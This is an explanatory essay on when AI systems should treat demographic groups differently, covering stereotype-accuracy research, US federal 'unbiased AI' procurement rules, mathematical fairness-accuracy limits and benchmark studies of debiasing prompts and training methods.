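Some psychologists argue that the stereotypes critics object to are often accurate. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) reviewed studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with measures such as census figures. They call stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology". They acknowledge exceptions, especially beliefs about national character, and add that when people have useful information about an individual, they rely mainly on that.

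If they are right, being false can't be what makes a belief a stereotype. But as Bian and Cimpian (2017) pointed out in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, a reply to Jussim, the studies mostly test numerical beliefs, such as what percentage of a group finishes school, and people rarely talk about groups in percentages. They usually use generics, which are general statements without "all", "most" or "some", such as "girls like dolls".

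Generics are hard to check against data. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out in *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does. We readily extend a trait from a few members to the whole kind if the trait is dangerous. Leslie argues that the same tendency contributes to prejudice, as when violence by a few Muslims leads people to accept a general claim about Muslims.

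Experimental evidence suggests that the wording matters. For *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012), Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek read people a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies. Some heard "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same fact about a single Zarpie. Adults and four-year-olds who heard the generic version were more likely to treat being a Zarpie as inborn and as an explanation for how a person behaves.

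In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* (2017), Jennifer Saul doubts that generics deserve to be singled out. A sentence with "most" in it can also demean a group, and generics such as "women are paid less than men" are politically useful. Her objection counts against banning generics in a system that writes about groups, but the system still has good reason to give the figure when it has one.

Precise figures don't end the dispute, because someone can still apply them to an individual. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Rima Basu (2019) supposes that statistics show Black diners tip less on average, and that a waiter therefore concludes the Black man at his table will tip badly. Basu holds that the waiter wrongs the diner by believing this, even if he has followed the evidence and the belief turns out to be true, because an unjust society can produce good evidence for demeaning beliefs.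 On a related view, called moral encroachment, a belief that risks wronging someone needs more evidence to be justified.

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Georgi Gardiner (2018) replies that moral considerations shouldn't change what the evidence supports. Gardiner discusses someone who meets a woman at a firm where most of the women are administrative assistants and concludes that she is probably one too. Gardiner traces the moral problem with this conclusion to the person's wider understanding, such as what they think women are suited to. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jessie Munton (2019) identifies a similar fault, in which a statistic can be accurate while the person using it is mistaken about where else it holds. "Most surgeons here are men" may be true, but it will mislead a reader who assumes it is equally true of surgeons now in training.

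A system's output is published or sent to somebody, so its designer doesn't have to decide whether a private belief can wrong anyone. Gardiner and defenders of moral encroachment would both reject a plain "he" for an unnamed surgeon, but they disagree about adding "probably". Gardiner would ask whether the evidence supports the word, while a defender of moral encroachment would also ask what happens to the person if the guess is wrong. Asking both questions is safer for text about real people, who often never see the guess and so can't correct it.

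### What the US government asks of its suppliers

In the United States, federal procurement policy now partly governs this choice. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

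The order's broad definition of DEI covers suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which few people would defend. It also covers the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The order's first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Wang and colleagues open their paper with a similar failure, Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis, but explain it in nearly the opposite way. They blame a notion of fairness that ignores differences between groups, whereas the order attributes the failure to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Under both approaches, pictures of historical people should match the facts. The approaches differ on normative questions. A model built to endorse affirmative action,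 for example, would do well on Wang and colleagues' benchmark but could breach the order.

The order lets developers build in an ideological judgement if the user's prompt calls for it or if the user can readily find out about it. Suppliers can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), specifications or evaluations. A faithful summary of an article on systemic racism should comply, because the user asked for it. It is less clear whether a disclosed diversity instruction for open prompts would be acceptable, since the order's definition of DEI seems to describe exactly such an instruction.

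The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. Agencies must at least request four things from a supplier:

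- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The memo sets no pass mark and gives no test for deciding whether an output is biased. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies buying image generators should use it as a guide where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

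Agencies have since carried out the policy in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) made it mandatory in its own purchasing in May. In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied model contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, loosened its requirements after companies objected to its drafts. Its final clause drops the ban on ideological judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, although the government can still test it for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect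 on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

These conditions apply to sales to the federal government, and the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate what AI models do in the private marketplace. A company that sells to federal agencies needs accurate answers to descriptive questions and a written record of any values it has built into its models. Other developers would also benefit from keeping such a record, whatever values they choose.

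### A procedure for deciding

No single goal suits every request, but a designer can work out which should govern by asking five questions in turn.

If the output is based on a source text, it should keep the source's demographic information at the same level of precision and add none, even if the addition would be true. If the source uses demeaning language that the reader needs to know about, the output should make clear whose language it is.

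When a question is factual, the system should give the accurate answer, including any difference between groups and when and where that difference was found. If the answer depends on a value, the system should either name the value or set out the main positions. In areas such as hiring, the law may already determine what is allowed.

If the prompt states a person's identity or historical fact establishes it, the system should follow it. Otherwise, a text can often leave identity unstated, and a translator can offer alternatives. A picture has to show somebody, so variety across many pictures is a reasonable aim, but only when neither the prompt nor history specifies identity.

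What the system should be faithful to depends on who is being described. For a real person, it should use the person's own description where it is known and should never infer their group from their name. For a whole group, it should prefer statistics to generic statements about its members. For invented characters, the designer has to look at who gets which role across many outputs.

A system can draw a false distinction or miss a real one, and these errors often harm different people. For example, a health leaflet that omits one group's higher risk of a disease harms readers in that group, while a translation that wrongly guesses a stranger's gender harms the stranger. The system should require stronger evidence when the person harmed can't correct the mistake, and should ask the user when a quick question would settle the matter.

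| Request | What governs | A sound output |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article about Eze | The source | Keeps "Nigerian-born" and attributes "the real doctor" to the patients |
| "What share of US surgeons are women?" | The facts | Gives the figure with its year and source |
| "Should our hospital try to recruit more Black surgeons?" | The law and a stated value | Gives the figures and the legal limits, then the case for each position |
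| Draw the signing of the US Constitution | History | Shows the men who were there |
| Write a story about a surgeon | Diverse representation | Varies the surgeon across stories and ties no trait to a group |
| Write a short biography of a living person | The facts and the person's own description | Uses the person's own terms and guesses nothing from the name |

Sometimes two of these considerations conflict in one request, as with the articles that called Tom Daley gay. Attribution usually resolves the conflict. "The paper described Daley as gay" is true to the source and does not contradict his own account. If his sexuality has no bearing on the story, the summary can leave it out.

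## How far accuracy and equal representation conflict mathematically

The procedure above requires a system to be accurate in some answers and even-handed in others. Two mathematical results make precise some designers' worry that this is impossible because every gain in fairness reduces accuracy. Both results apply to fewer cases than people often assume.

### The limit on a single question

Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a model which of *k* groups has the highest unemployment rate, and the model names the correct group in a share *a* of its answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, worked out how evenly the answers can then be spread over the groups. They measure evenness with entropy:

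*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers that name the first group, and so on. Entropy is 0 when every answer names the same group and reaches its maximum, ln *k*, when the answers name all *k* groups equally often. Dividing it by ln *k* gives a score between 0 and 1.

The accuracy fixes one of the shares at *a*, so the shares of the wrong groups must add up to 1 − *a*. Entropy is highest when those shares are equal. (If one wrong group gets 20% of the answers and another gets 10%, giving each 15% raises the entropy.) Each wrong group then gets (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1), and the highest possible evenness is

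[−*a* ln *a* − (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / ln *k*

With two groups and 90% accuracy, the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum is 0.325/0.693, or 0.47. With four groups and 70% accuracy, each wrong group gets 10% of the answers, and the ratio is 0.940/1.386, or 0.68.

| Accuracy | Highest evenness, two groups | Highest evenness, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
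| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

No training method can improve on these figures, because they follow from the definitions alone. But a model can easily perform worse than they allow, and one that is both inaccurate and uneven in its representation has room to improve in both respects.

### Why a model that always says "men" counts as fair

Huang and colleagues also use a second measure. For each statistic they ask which group has the highest figure and which has the lowest, then compare the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

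*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + … + *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ)

The *p*s are the shares of answers to the "highest" question, and the *q*s are the shares for "lowest". The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares match. The similarity score calculated from it is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the answers diverge.

A model that says "men" every time gives matching answers to both questions, so its similarity is 1 even though its evenness is 0. The published scores fit a simple rule for combining the two measures:

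fairness = 1 − (1 − evenness)(1 − similarity)

A perfect score on either measure is therefore enough for a perfect score overall. A model that always says "men" and a model that chooses "men" or "women" by coin flip both get one. This is partly reasonable, because a model that names men as both the richest and the poorest group isn't linking wealth to either sex. But a hundred stories from that model would include no women, so a designer who wants varied characters should check evenness separately.

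### What the 2024 models scored

The researchers' benchmark, Fact-or-Fair, uses 19 US statistics, including weekly income and deaths from COVID-19. Its objective questions ask which group has the highest or lowest figure. Its subjective questions describe everyday situations involving people with randomly generated profiles, and the researchers assume that a fair model will choose between the groups at random. They tested six language models and four image generators, mostly from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

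The table gives the results for GPT-4o. All scores are out of 100, so an evenness of 0.47 would appear as 47.

| GPT-4o's task | Accuracy | Evenness | Similarity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, gender | 95.6 | 3.1 | about 0 | 3.1 |
| Objective, race | 54.6 | 3.5 | about 0 | 3.5 |
| Subjective, gender | 54.4 | 97.1 | 93.5 | 99.8 |
| Subjective, race | 29.7 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 98.6 |
| Subjective with statistics in the prompt, gender | 63.9 | 83.9 | 64.3 | 94.2 |
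| Subjective with statistics in the prompt, race | 47.1 | 82.3 | 39.8 | 89.4 |

Averaged over all the subjective questions, including some with other kinds of added context, GPT-4o's fairness was 98.4 for gender and 96.2 for race.

The low evenness on objective questions reveals little about the model. The researchers asked each question three times at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), so the model had hardly any chance to vary its answers. On race questions, for example, accuracy was 54.6%, which allowed an evenness as high as 86, but the actual figure was 3.5. GPT-4o mostly repeated its mistakes, which lowered its accuracy without making its answers more even. Huang and colleagues suggest that race questions were harder partly because organisations define racial categories differently.

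The image generators did worse on facts. DALL-E 3, the best of them, scored 58.4 for gender and 30.3 for race, where guessing would give about 50 and 25. Midjourney's race score was close to guessing, but its evenness was only 56, so it could have improved on both measures. These figures are rough because software judged the race of the people in the pictures, and it was wrong about 20% of the time in a check on 100 images. The paper's fairness score of 30.4 for Flux-1.1-Pro on subjective race questions also looks like a mistake, because the model's evenness of 57.4 and similarity of 30.3 combine to about 70.

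### The conflict lies within a question

On gender, GPT-4o scored high for accuracy on one kind of question and high for fairness on the other. Both scores can be high because the limit applies to each question separately. A system can consistently say that most US surgeons are men and still write about women surgeons in half of its stories. Accuracy and equal representation conflict only when a designer wants both from the same answer, or when a system treats every question alike.

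A system that distinguishes factual questions from open requests, even imperfectly, can be both more accurate and more even than one that treats them alike. Suppose a system handles every two-group question in the same way and names the statistically correct group 90% of the time. Its evenness on open requests can't exceed 0.47. A second system sorts the questions but misclassifies one in ten of each kind. It answers correctly when it recognises a factual question and guesses when it doesn't, so it is right 95% of the time. On open requests, it varies its answers fully in nine cases out of ten and gives a fixed answer in the tenth, for an average evenness of 0.9.

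Sorting requests is harder outside a benchmark, because the wording of a request may not show which kind it is. Someone who asks for "a typical American nurse" may want the most common kind of nurse or just an ordinary-looking person.

### Is a random answer a fair one?

The fairness scores for subjective questions are based on the assumption that a fair model answers at random. Random choice is reasonable when a picture has to show somebody or when two equally deserving people want the same prize, but less reasonable for judgements about people. Suppose a user describes a man and a woman with similar profiles and asks which is more likely to have committed a theft. A model that picks at random will accuse someone without grounds each time, even though it accuses men and women equally often across many such questions.

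A better answer is that the profiles don't give enough information to decide. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which "unknown" is the correct answer whenever the question gives too little information. But when models abstain often, few answers are left for comparing groups. On a dataset about race and social class, one of the paper's fairness measures had no finite value for any model except Llama-3.

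The assumption is weakest when the prompt supplies a true base rate (how common something is in each group). Some of Huang and colleagues' subjective questions did this. GPT-4o then shifted its answers towards the groups indicated by the statistics, as the last two rows of the table show, which lowered its fairness score. The researchers call this shift "representativeness bias" and class it as a cognitive error.

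Psychologists usually use that term for judging people by how well they resemble a stereotype, which often leads to the opposite mistake. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* gives a standard example. A study has 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and Jake, a participant picked at random, is well spoken and lives in a posh suburb. Many people ignore the base rate and say that Jake is probably a doctor.

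Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence about an individual. For a person who has performed surgery, it can be written as

odds of being a doctor = prior odds × (how common surgery is among doctors ÷ how common it is among others)

Suppose the odds that a staff member at a certain hospital is a doctor are 2 to 1 for a man and 1 to 2 for a woman, and that having performed surgery is 50 times as common among doctors as among other staff. If we learn that a man and a woman there have both performed surgery, the odds rise to 100 to 1 for him and 25 to 1 for her, or probabilities of 99% and 96%. The gap between them falls from 33 percentage points to 3. Good information about an individual can therefore make a base rate nearly irrelevant, even when the base rate is accurate.

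People are uneasy about even this small difference. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) found in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* that participants used gender base rates in their own estimates but criticised the morality and intelligence of someone else who did so. Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. The models rated a person who said that, if a man and a woman had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. On 1-to-7 scales of fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, while the human medians were 3 to 4.

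"Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word for the models' answers in the surgery case. Earlier in the study, both models almost always put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. If that estimate is right, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the man and the woman. The models also condemned similar judgements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Base rates matter more there, since many people who have put out a fire are not firefighters. But those trials didn't collect the models' own probability estimates, so they can't show that the models contradicted themselves.

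Whether random answers are fair depends on the task. If a user asks how likely something is, the system should use a relevant base rate and say how little that rate reveals about one person. If the user wants a decision about two people, the system should ask for information about each of them.

### When predictions must be independent of group

The second mathematical result concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Many designers want a classifier to output "yes" at the same rate for every group, a rule called demographic parity or statistical parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under this rule the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

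To prove this, let *p* and *q* be the true shares of "yes" cases in the two groups, and suppose the classifier outputs "yes" for a share *r* of each group. In the first group, the share of "yes" outputs differs from the true share by |*p* − *r*|, so the classifier must be wrong about at least that share of people. In the second group, it must be wrong about at least |*q* − *r*|. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |*p* − *q*| for any *r*.

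Suppose a classifier reads biographies of 100 men and 100 women and decides who is a surgeon. Thirty of the men and 10 of the women are surgeons. If the classifier picks 20 people from each group, it must miss at least 10 male surgeons and wrongly pick at least 10 women. If it picks 30 from each, it can classify every man correctly, but it wrongly picks at least 20 women. Either way, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

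The overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. If 900 men and 100 women have the same base rate, a classifier that picks 30% of each group could be wrong about only 20 of the 1,000 people, all of them women.

Relaxing the rule so that the classifier can return "yes" more often for one group lowers the minimum total error by the size of the allowed difference. In the surgeon example, allowing a difference of 15 points lowers the minimum from 20 points to 5.

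Zhao and Gordon tested their result on 1994 US census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. An ordinary neural network predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 18.9 percentage points, and its error rates for men and women added up to 27.5 points. The researchers then trained the network to hide a person's sex from a second network trying to guess it. This cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the total error to 29.5. Making the penalty for revealing sex ten times as strong cut the difference by only another 0.4 points, to 2.8, but added 6.5 points of error, bringing the total to 36.0. The theorem didn't require these increases in error, because its minimum at full parity is 19.7 points and the original network was already above that.

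### Other fairness rules

A perfect classifier would pick 30 men and 10 women, so it would break demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that it would satisfy accuracy parity, which requires only equal error rates. It would also satisfy equalised odds, which requires groups to have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed cases.

A classifier that makes mistakes also can't have the same detection rate, precision and false positive rate for two groups when the base rates differ. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates it. Suppose 50% of comments about one group are abusive, compared with 30% of comments about another. If a filter catches 80% of the abuse aimed at each group, and 80% of the comments it flags are abusive in both cases, it must wrongly flag 20%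 of the harmless comments about the first group but only 8.6% of those about the second.

These limits leave much room for improvement in practice. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that brought comment moderation closer to equalised odds and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data. Both results are consistent with the theorems, because developers can fix a system's avoidable mistakes without reaching any limit.

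### Which text tasks the base-rate theorem covers

Zhao and Gordon's theorem applies when each input has a true answer and the designer requires equal rates of "yes" across groups. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, study such a task, in which a language model reads a biography and chooses one of 28 occupations. Statistical parity requires the model to choose each occupation at the same rate for women and men, so the theorem applies to every occupation that women and men actually hold at different rates. The theorem doesn't cover the paper's test on abusive comments, which only required equal rates of false alarms for comments about different religions.

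The theorem's most extreme case is guessing a person's gender. If the guesses must be independent of the person's actual gender, the error rates for women and men add up to 100%. For example, a translator that always writes "he" satisfies demographic parity, with an error rate of 0% for men and 100% for women.

Formal equality is a different requirement from demographic parity, though the two are easily confused. If every biography states the person's job, a classifier can use the job and ignore the pronouns. It would be perfectly accurate, and it would pass every test with counterfactual pairs because changing "he" to "she" would never change its output. It would still label more men than women as surgeons, because more of the men are surgeons.

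The theorem usually doesn't apply to summaries and translations either, because they are meant to keep what the source says about each person, and nobody requires them to mention a trait equally often for every group.

An open request for a story about a surgeon has no true answer, so the theorem has no error rate to limit.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose model can satisfy fairness rules designed for narrow prediction tasks, because such a model serves too many groups and purposes. The argument is practical and doesn't show that each separate task involves a trade-off.

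## Getting a model to treat groups differently only when it should

A system can give accurate answers to factual questions and varied answers to open requests if it can tell when a difference between groups matters. Most of the evidence on whether language models can do this comes from a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Only half the questions in each set call for a distinction between two groups.

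Four of the sets are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, law and asylum. The correct answer to one question in the law set is that a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews but not to Presbyterians, because US law lets religious organisations favour members of their own faith. The other four sets are normative and cover harmful assumptions, offensive remarks, affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

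Many questions that require treating groups differently have a similar counterpart that doesn't. The costume-party question about a war bonnet has a counterpart about a tiara, which either guest may wear. According to the answer key for the asylum set, Protestants from Mexico have a better claim than Catholics, but neither Christians nor Buddhists from Cambodia have a better claim than the other group.

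### Two scores for two kinds of mistake

A model can miss a real difference between groups or invent one, so the benchmark has two scores. The table shows how to calculate each score from the answers, using hypothetical results for one set.

| Type of question | Picks one group | Picks the other group | Answers "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a distinction | A = 600 (correct) | B = 100 | C = 300 |
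| Does not call for one | D = 100 | E = 100 | F = 800 (correct) |

The first score, DiffAware, is the share of the questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group:

DiffAware = A/(A + B + C) = 600/1,000 = 0.60

The second, CtxtAware, compares those correct distinctions with the cases where the model singled out a group for no good reason:

CtxtAware = A/(A + D + E) = 600/800 = 0.75

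A model that guesses at random scores about 0.33 on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model can score high on CtxtAware while recognising few real differences. If it picked the right group ten times and answered "no difference" to everything else, its CtxtAware would be a perfect 1.00 and its DiffAware 0.01.

Now suppose a designer adds "be unbiased" to the prompt, and the model becomes less likely to name any group. A, B and C might change to 300, 50 and 650, and D, E and F to 20, 20 and 960. DiffAware falls to 0.30, while CtxtAware rises to 300/340, or 0.88. The model gets 63% of all 2,000 questions right, down from 70%. A designer who looked only at CtxtAware would conclude that the instruction had worked.

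### What "be unbiased" does to the answers

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, rarely passed 0.75 despite near-perfect scores on older fairness tests. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, also had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores. The researchers suspect that DiffAware depends more on how developers train a model to follow instructions and behave well. Both scores were better after this training in the five models they could compare with untuned versions.

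They also tried four published debiasing instructions on three of the larger models. Nearly every combination lowered DiffAware, most of all on the normative sets. The instructions also changed some correct factual answers. For example, a model that had rightly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Asylum was the exception, perhaps because models instructed to be fair tended to grant one group's claim rather than deny both.

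One of the four instructions tells the model to imagine the question with all protected characteristics removed. A model that does this can't say which group is overrepresented, so part of the damage comes from complying with the instruction. But shorter instructions that only asked for an unbiased answer also did harm.

Wang and colleagues then tried the opposite, with prompts explaining that fair treatment can mean different treatment. These raised DiffAware scores on the normative sets, but CtxtAware scores generally fell because the models also began to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. A general instruction in either direction seems to change how often a model distinguishes between groups without making it much better at judging when it should.

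Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, found an extreme form of the same effect in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They asked it the affirmative-action questions, told it "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and asked again. DiffAware fell from 0.77 to 0.05 and CtxtAware rose from 0.58 to a perfect 1.00. The model had stopped singling out groups wrongly because it had almost stopped singling them out at all. It now got 52% of the questions right, barely above the 50% it would have scored by answering "no difference" every time. Repeating the question without that instruction seems to have lowered DiffAware much less, to 0.63, although the study's tables are inconsistent about which of two prompts produced that figure.

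Other recent results on telling models to avoid bias are mixed. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) found that such instructions made AI recommendations fairer, but that some of them overcorrected towards one group, for instance with news about women's empowerment. *DeFrame* (2026) found that these prompts reduce bias but don't make a model consistent when someone frames the same question differently. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), a prompt to avoid stereotypes brought no statistically significant improvement in generated profiles, whereas a similar instruction tended to help in the StereoTales stories. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that three ordinary models' average scores on tests of fairness and general reasoning fell by between 6.7 and 13.5 points when the models were asked to correct their own bias. A designer using such an instruction should test it on the actual task, including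 cases where the right answer mentions a difference between groups.

### Deciding first whether the group matters

Zhang and colleagues think models can recognise relevant differences between groups but often take a shortcut. Psychologists have found that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead. Similarly, a model asked about affirmative action should work out whether group membership matters in this case and what follows if it does, but it may just check that both groups get the same treatment, which is easier.

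One remedy is to split the task into two steps. The prompt first sets out John Rawls's two principles of justice, using the liberty principle as a label for equal treatment and the difference principle as a label for justified distinction. The model replies with only the label it chooses for the question. It then answers the question with that label in its context.

The researchers compared this two-step method with four alternatives: asking the plain question, asking the model to reconsider its answer, giving it the two principles without the separate labelling step, and showing it one solved example of each kind from the same question set. They tested all five methods on ten models and the four normative question sets. They left out the descriptive sets because a wrong answer there may just mean the model doesn't know the fact. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the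 40 combinations of model and question set.

Its CtxtAware was much weaker. It ranked fourth of the five methods on average for affirmative action and slightly lower for cultural appropriation. The table shows the results on the affirmative-action questions for GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.1, a large Chinese model.

| Model and method | DiffAware | CtxtAware | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
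| GPT-5.6-Luna, plain question | 0.77 | 0.58 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, told to be unbiased | 0.05 | 1.00 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, two steps | 0.90 | 0.51 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, two steps with correct labels supplied | 0.92 | 0.82 | 86% |
| GLM-5.1, plain question | 0.12 | 0.89 | 55% |
| GLM-5.1, told to be unbiased | 0.05 | 0.96 | 52% |
| GLM-5.1, two steps | 0.79 | 0.68 | 71% |
| GLM-5.1, two steps with correct labels supplied | 0.79 | 0.90 | 85% |

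The method clearly helped GLM-5.1, which had almost always answered that neither group needed extra help. But GPT-5.6-Luna already singled out a group too often, and the two steps made this worse, so it gave fewer correct answers than before.

The cause is the labelling step. GPT-5.6-Luna chose "difference" for 97% of the affirmative-action questions, and five of the ten models chose it for every one, although only half of the questions warranted it. Zhang and colleagues call this failure heuristic displacement, meaning that the models now use the shortcut to choose the label instead of the answer. The wording may contribute, since Rawls's difference principle is about helping the least advantaged and can easily seem to fit a question about raising a group's representation.

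When the researchers supplied the correct labels, both models got about 85% of these questions right. That suggests designers should put most of their effort into labelling, at least for this kind of question. The second failure the study describes is that better labels made little difference on the sets about harmful assumptions and offensive remarks. GPT-5.6-Luna got 69.0% of the questions about offensive remarks right with correct labels and 68.4% with deliberately wrong ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had a slightly higher DiffAware with the wrong labels.

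### Is equal treatment really the default?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the shortcut in the models' neurons, the small units whose numerical outputs a network passes from layer to layer. They could do this only for the seven smaller models. They ran each affirmative-action question once with the correct label and once with the opposite one, and noted which neurons changed most. Switching off the 100 neurons per layer most closely tied to the correct label lowered accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on questions that called for a distinction and by 20.4 points on questions that did not. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

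The neurons tied to equal treatment were fewer and more closely coordinated than those tied to difference. In six of the seven models, they were also more active in over 70% of cases when the model answered the plain question. The researchers see this as a sign that equal treatment is the easy default.

The switching-off experiment is good evidence that these neurons carry the effect of the label, but weaker evidence about what a model does without one. Models' answers without a label often don't fit the theory. In Llama-3.1-8B, equal-treatment neurons were the more active set in 1,963 of 2,000 cases, yet the published scores imply that the model named a group in at least 1,215 of its 2,000 answers on affirmative action. On the questions about harmful assumptions, the scores imply that four of the small models never chose "neither" when it was correct. GLM-5.1's answers do look like an equal-treatment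 shortcut, so the theory may describe some models and topics better than others.

The study also limited each answer to one token, so models could not reason in writing before answering. Models that reason first might need the two-step prompt less, or might sort the questions better with it.

### When better verdicts come with worse explanations

Models can be trained to do the sorting step directly. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to judge whether answering a question from the benchmark requires recognising a real difference between groups. The model gives a short explanation and then a verdict of "yes" or "no", without answering the question.

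Before training, 89% of Llama-3-8B's verdicts were "yes", although only about half should have been. It was correct on only 11% of the questions that called for equal treatment. This matches the labels in Zhang and colleagues' first step. Small models tend to answer "yes" when asked directly whether a group difference matters. The paper starts from the claim that safety training makes models blind to identity, which is hard to reconcile with a model that treats group differences as relevant in nearly every case.

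DART stands for "Distill-Audit-Repair Training", after its three stages.

**Distil.** A larger model, DeepSeek-Chat, receives 4,800 training questions along with the correct verdicts and writes an explanation of two to four sentences for each. The small model then trains on these explanations and verdicts. This produced almost all of the gain in accuracy, which rose from 39.0% to 68.8% over the whole process. (The starting figure is below the 50% that a coin flip would earn because the untrained model gave no usable verdict on 27% of the questions.)

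Pan and colleagues found that the model's explanations got worse as its verdicts improved, which they call harm drift. In their example, a Catholic diocese wants to hire a Catholic as its director of religious education. The original model says that identity shouldn't matter, which is wrong but harmless. The trained model correctly says that it may matter, which a test of verdicts alone would record as an improvement, but it explains that Catholics have "superior moral understanding".

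The researchers compared the small model's explanations for 1,624 test questions before and after training. A toxicity classifier picked out those whose score had risen by more than 0.01, and DeepSeek-Chat then judged whether the new explanation was more harmful. It confirmed 435 cases, or 27% of the test questions. Only 2% of the larger model's explanations had such problems, so the small model was not just copying them. When people checked 200 pairs of explanations, they agreed with 82 of the 97 cases that DeepSeek-Chat had flagged and found 20 that it had missed.

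DeepSeek-Chat wrote a safer explanation for each confirmed case. The small model was then retrained on these explanations and the original examples, with the most serious cases appearing more often. Harmful cases fell from 435 to 119, and the accuracy of the verdicts barely changed.

Asking for safer text from the start worked less well. When Pan and colleagues limited the explanations to one or two sentences in the first stage, harmful cases fell to 95, but accuracy on equal-treatment questions dropped from about 72% to 52%. The small model apparently needed the longer explanations to learn when a difference does not matter.

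Accuracy rose from 11% to 73% on questions that called for equal treatment, but stayed at about 65% on questions that called for a distinction. So the training taught the model to make fewer unwarranted distinctions, but not to recognise real differences any better.

The repair figures deserve more caution. In the repair stage, the researchers trained the model on questions from the test set, with the correct verdicts included, then counted harmful explanations on the same test set. They say this was deliberate, but it means the fall in harmful explanations from 435 to 119 may not carry over to new questions. Some of the published numbers also conflict. Accuracy of 65.1% on the factual sets and 97.0% on the normative sets would average about 81%, well above the reported 68.8%. Similarly, 7% of the repaired explanations still count as harm drift, which requires a toxicity score above 0.01,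 yet 95% of the repaired explanations reportedly score below about 0.0001.

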